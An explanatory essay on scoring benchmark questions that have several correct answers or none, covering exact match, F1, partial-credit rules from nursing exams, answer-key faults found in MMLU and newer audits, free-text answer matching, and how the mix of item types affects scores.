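Exact match gives the same score to a model that can find primes and one that never reads the numbers. Mean F1 separates those two, but it scores selecting everything slightly above always saying "none", even though selecting everything never produces a fully correct reply. Neither average shows what a model does when there is no correct answer, but the columns for each number of correct answers do, so a test should report its results that way.

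Adding up the selections across all items before calculating F1 would hide even more. The model that answers "none" would score 0, because a correct empty reply adds nothing to the count of correct selections. Picking one option would score 0.57, and selecting every option would score 0.42.

Separate results for each group also let readers weight the groups to match their own questions. If 80% of someone's questions have one answer, 10% have none and 10% have three, a model that always picks one option can get an exact match on at most 80% of them. Each group needs enough items to give a precise score. With 100 items and a score near 50%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way.

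### Partial credit and deductions

Exams for people also use either all-or-nothing marking or partial credit. The NCLEX, the licensing exam for nurses in the United States, used to give credit only for a complete set of correct answers. NursesLabs' *Tips When Answering Select All That Apply* told candidates to expect no partial credit and said that at least two options would always be right. According to UWorld's *About Next Generation NCLEX-RN® & NCLEX-PN® Exams*, the version introduced in April 2023 gives partial credit.

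Before the change, *Next Generation NCLEX Update* (Dickison, 2021) illustrated the new rules with a question about which of five countries (France, Mexico, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) are in North America. If the question says "select all that apply", each right selection earns a point and each wrong one loses a point. If it asks "which three", wrong selections lose no points, since a candidate who follows the instructions can't select everything. When two parts belong together, such as a country and its capital, only the complete pair earns a point.

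The table applies these rules, and the measures for sets, to the same question.

| Reply | Exact match | F1 | Jaccard | Right selections | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico, Canada | 0 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| France, Mexico, Canada | 0 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| All five countries | 0 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

Counting only right selections gives full marks to a candidate who ticks every box. F1 reduces that reward but still gives ticking every box a higher score than a reply with two right countries and one wrong one. Deducting points for wrong selections removes this advantage, and Dickison cites preventing guessing and "gaming" as a reason for such a rule.

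According to slides published by AACN, an association of American nursing schools, the exam also rounds negative totals up to zero. On a question with no right option, every candidate would then score 0, whether they correctly selected nothing or selected everything. A benchmark that used the nursing rule would still need the convention for empty sets.

The exam also gives partial credit to estimate each candidate's ability more precisely. It uses this estimate to choose questions that suit the candidate. NCSBN (2023), the council that runs the exam, explains that a question with partial credit has a separate difficulty for each possible number of points. The difference between two points and three therefore provides information that right-or-wrong marking discards.

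The scoring rule can greatly change a score. *Use of Multiple-Select Multiple-Choice Items in a Dental Undergraduate Curriculum* applied many published scoring methods to the same 1,931 student responses, on 48 questions with several right options. The average score per question ranged from 0.50 to 0.98 depending on the method. In *INPRESS*, a survey of clinical knowledge with 303 respondents, one question had an average score of 0.82 when only right selections counted and 0.16 after deductions for wrong ones, because most respondents had selected the right answer but also wrong ones.

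Universities haven't settled on one rule either. *Use of Multiple-Choice Items in Summative Examinations* found no standard scoring method among German dental schools, none of which deducted points. *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, a review of marking rules, argues that deductions discourage students from answering and may not be legally acceptable in some countries, including Germany.

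These objections matter less for language models, which have no legal right to a fair exam and, as the experiments with penalties showed, often don't adjust their answers to the stakes stated in their prompts. But a benchmark also has less need for deductions, because it can report precision and recall separately, whereas a single score after deductions would again combine wrong selections and missed answers. Reporting exact match, precision and recall for each number of correct answers gives more information than any one partial-credit rule.

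### Accidental answer sets in ordinary benchmarks

Tests that are supposed to have one right option per question also contain questions with several or none. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. The experts first judged whether the question and options were clear, then whether exactly one option was right, and finally whether the key marked it. The checked questions form a dataset called MMLU-Redux. Weighting each subject by its size gives these estimates for all 14,042 questions:

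| Fault | Share of MMLU | Approximate number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear question | 2.47% | 347 |
| Several right options | 1.54% | 216 |
| Wrong option marked as right | 1.42% | 199 |
| No right option | 0.62% | 87 |
| Unclear options | 0.44% | 62 |
| Total | 6.49% | 911 |

MMLU therefore contains about 300 questions that unintentionally have no correct answer or more than one. In some, someone probably removed the right option when cutting the list from five options to four. Others include both the right answer and a synonym of it. In one logic question, the key marks (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C wrong, though they mean the same thing.

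A careful model loses credit on these questions if it checks every option and reports that two are right, or that none is, because its reply doesn't match the key. A solver that knew every answer and always returned the complete set would lose about 3.6 points on MMLU, even without counting the unclear questions. If it had to choose a single letter, it would still lose about half the credit on questions with two right options. A model that picks the least incorrect option, however, may match the key even when no option is right.

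The faults are concentrated in certain subjects. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions were faulty, 33 of them because of a wrong key. Gema and colleagues compared ten models' published virology scores with their scores on the 43 sound questions. Accuracy rose from 55–60% to 86–93%. They present Llama 3.1 405B's move from 16th place to first as evidence that faulty questions distort rankings. But with so few questions, only one right answer separated first place (40) from fifth (39). The rise in every model's score is much better evidence that the faulty questions did harm than the changes in rank are.

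In professional law and formal logic, models did about as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones, or better. Gema and colleagues suggest that the models may have memorized the faulty keys. A simpler possibility is that the models matched the keys by luck. In both subjects, most of the faulty questions had several right options (11 of 18 in law and 9 of 13 in logic), so a model that picks any of them will often match the key.

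#### Harder versions with more right answers

Making a test harder by adding options can accidentally create extra correct answers. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used language models to look for flaws in popular benchmarks. They flagged 10% of questions in MMLU for having a distractor that was actually correct, and 22% in MMLU-Pro, which expanded MMLU's four options to ten. One question asks how much an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The answer key says "zero", but a language model had added "does not change" as a distractor.

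The 10% for MMLU is far above the 1.54% that human experts found, so the automatic checker probably flagged many questions wrongly. The comparison between versions is more informative than either figure. Repairing a test can also work, as the share of questions flagged for several right answers fell from 18% in the commonsense test HellaSwag to 4% in GoldenSwag, a filtered version of it.

In *Turkish MMLU Pro*, Bayram (2026) added five options to each of 12,000 five-option Turkish questions. A language model selected the added options from other questions on the same subject. On 981 questions available in both versions, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy fell from 93.7% with five options to 83.1% with ten. It lost credit on 115 questions that it had answered correctly with five options, and on 102 of those it chose an added option.

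The loss was 24.4 points on negatively worded questions, such as which item does *not* belong to a category, and 5.9 points on the rest. A wrong option borrowed from another question can easily fall outside the new question's category, which makes it a correct answer to a negatively worded question. The model selecting the options had instructions to avoid this, but it had to return five options even when none were suitable.

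The comparison doesn't isolate this effect, because the order and letters of the options also changed. But a check of 200 questions supports the explanation. Weighted for how the questions were sampled, one reviewer's records imply that about 19% of the whole test has several right answers. The other's imply 15%, with a further 8% unresolved. The reviewers weren't subject experts, and they saw each other's answers when correcting their own, so their estimates aren't independent. Bayram does not recommend using the test to rank models.

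#### Newer audits

Some newer and harder benchmarks have much higher fault rates than MMLU. *HLE-Verified (2026)* reviewed all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam. It accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. *Before They Can Solve (2026)* examined 1,682 multiple-choice questions about repairing software, partly by running the code. In 43.2% of them, the marked option was wrong or was not the only correct one. An automated reviewer made these judgements, so the exact figure is uncertain.

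*Jais 3 (2026)* describes an audit of 15 sets of Arabic questions. Of the items removed, 12% had several right options and 9% had none. Translation often caused problems because it can change which answer is right.

Faults also spread from one test to another. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory (2026)* found errors from MMLU-Pro's answer key in later benchmarks built from its questions, sometimes in many variants of the same question. Correcting the original key doesn't correct these copies. The paper also found questions with duplicate options and questions whose answer depends on a convention.

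### Checking the answer key

Many audits start with the questions that strong models get wrong, because a faulty key is a likely reason. This saves work but misses questions where the models' answers match a faulty key. *BioEVAL (2026)*, a bioengineering benchmark, partly avoided this problem. After 21 models were tested on 380 questions, experts rechecked the 20 questions that the fewest models answered correctly and the 20 that every model answered correctly. They decided that 21 of these 40 needed to be revised or removed.

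Automatic warnings miss many faults. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes (2026)* looked for suspicious patterns in the probabilities that models give to the options. Experts had marked nine of the 373 MMLU questions in its sample as flawed, and its warnings caught only two to four of them. Such warnings can help reviewers decide where to look first, but a question without one may still be faulty.

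A more reliable procedure checks every option, whatever the key says:

1. A reviewer who can't see the key judges each option separately, and gives a reason for each rejection.
2. Where the subject allows it, a program works out the answer set independently.
3. If the set is empty, the program runs again with a looser constraint, to confirm that it can find answers at all.
4. Experts settle every disagreement with the key, and also check a random sample of the questions where everything agreed.

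Asking for a reason helps because "not the marked answer" isn't a reason to reject an option. *KLEAR* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule when generating Korean exam questions, requiring each distractor to represent an identifiable error. A language model then checks each question against eleven criteria, and only 31.9% of the 1,964 generated questions met all of them at the first attempt. Human reviewers examined 301 questions that had passed the automated stage, some after revision, and accepted 83.7% without further changes, so the automated checks had missed a problem in about one question in six.

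That procedure also discards any question that a weaker model answers correctly, to keep the test difficult. But this filter will keep some questions with wrong answer keys, because correct replies to them are marked as failures. This is another reason to have people check the remaining questions.

A program can provide better evidence that an answer set is empty than a reviewer, who may overlook an answer in a long table. But a program can also return nothing because of a mistake. For example, it might search the airport's list for flights after 20:00 and find none because it read the times as text or searched the wrong column. The same search for flights after 16:00 should find the Paris flight at 16:20 and the Rome flight at 17:45. If it also finds nothing, the program is faulty.

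The check should also confirm that everything the question presupposes exists, as Kaplan's query program did. The English wording needs a separate check, because a program that tests only the formal query can't catch translation errors like those in TDBench.

Answer keys for questions that ask for a list need this kind of review as much as keys for questions with printed options. *IslamicTurathBench (2026)*, a benchmark on Islamic scholarship, includes open questions that ask for a certain number of items. Its audit corrected the list of accepted answers or the required number for 58 questions. An answer missing from the key penalizes models that give it and raises the recall of models that leave it out.

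### Marking free-text answers

Removing the options eliminates faulty distractors but makes marking harder. In *answer matching*, a model answers the question without options, and a second model decides whether the reply means the same as a reference answer. Chandak and colleagues found that this works very well when there is one right answer. On competition mathematics, they compared several marking methods with a program that checks whether two expressions are equal. They measured agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

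| Marking method | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by Qwen3-1.7B | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 judging without a reference answer | 0.72 |
| Judging each option as true or false | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

A small model that was given the right answer marked replies better than a far larger model that wasn't. Comparing a reply with a known answer is usually easier than solving the problem, but the marker still has to recognize different forms of the same answer. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem where GPT-5.6 Sol gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6). The reference answer was √6P/18, which is equal, but the benchmark's rule-based marker gave the reply no credit.

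Such mistakes can make up most of a model's apparent errors. Physicists reviewed 152 questions, drawn from three benchmarks, that GPT-5.6 Sol had seemingly failed on every attempt, and attributed only four of the failures to the model. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, removing faulty questions and correcting the marking raised the model's score from 47.3% to 78.7%. The corrected score may be somewhat too high, because the physicists checked only questions the model had missed and so couldn't find cases where its answer matched a wrong key.

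Matching can recognize equivalent expressions of one answer, but it fails when a question has several different answers and the key lists only one. If a question asks for a prime number between 28 and 32, the reference answer is 29, and a model answers 31, even a very capable matcher will correctly report that the two numbers differ, and the model will lose credit for a right answer.

Chandak and colleagues avoided this by keeping only questions that were specific enough without their options and had a single right answer. More than half of the questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond didn't meet these criteria. The remaining questions came more often from science and mathematics, so the filter also changed what the benchmark measured. Their results don't apply to questions with several answers, for which they recommend a list of reference answers.

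The marker can score a list as a set only if it processes the whole reply. A matcher that accepts any overlap with the key would give credit to a model that lists ten guesses, one of which is right. The marker should instead extract every answer from the reply and pair each with at most one entry in the key. Then "Bill Clinton" and "William Clinton" count as one right answer, and unmatched names lower precision. The marker also has to treat "none", "zero" and "there are no such flights" as the empty set, and record "I don't know" separately.

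Some questions have too many right answers to list. If the task is to draw a graph that contains a cycle, it is easy to check the reply for a cycle, but comparing it with a reference graph is hard and pointless, because most correct graphs differ from the reference. The same applies to requests for a prime number or a working program.

### The mix of item types

Even with a perfect answer key and a sound scoring rule, a model can get points without judging the options. If 70% of the items in a test have no right answer, a model that always says "none" scores 70% on exact match. A model that can judge options may also use this frequency, known as the *base rate*, when it is unsure.

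Suppose a model has low confidence in every option on 90% of the items that have no correct answer and on 20% of the items that have one. When a low-confidence item has a correct answer, the model's highest-ranked option is right 60% of the time. The table shows how many points the model would earn on its low-confidence items in two tests of 1,000 items each.

| Items with no answer | Doubtful items | Points for saying "none" | Points for choosing its favourite |
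|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 270 | 90 | 108 |
| 500 | 550 | 450 | 60 |

The model does best by guessing on the first test and saying "none" on the second. Its false-answer rate would then fall from 100% on the first test to 10% on the second, and its false-abstention rate would rise from 0% to 20%, although its ability to judge options is the same. Even sensitivity, which corrects for a fixed tendency to say "none", would rise from 0 to 70 percentage points, because the model never says "none" on the first test.

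A model can pick up the base rate from worked examples in the prompt, from other questions in the same prompt, or from training on similar items. This is probably why older models were reluctant to choose "none of the above". Asking each question in a separate prompt removes the second source. Testing a model on a different mix of questions than it was trained on shows how much it relies on the base rate. If its false-answer rate rises sharply when empty answers become rarer in training, the original result was partly due to the mix.

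Other features can reveal an item's type. If a builder deletes the right option without replacing it, the items with no answer have four options and the rest have five, so a model can learn to tell them apart by counting. Wording such as "if any" also reveals the type if it appears only where the answer is "none". Nursing candidates who know that at least two options are right have similar help, as did the models tested on SATA-BENCH.

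The safest design uses the same questions for every number of correct answers. For example, replacing options in the prime-number question gives versions with no primes, one prime or three, while the wording and the number of options stay the same. The test builder can then vary how often each version appears without changing the subject or difficulty of the questions.
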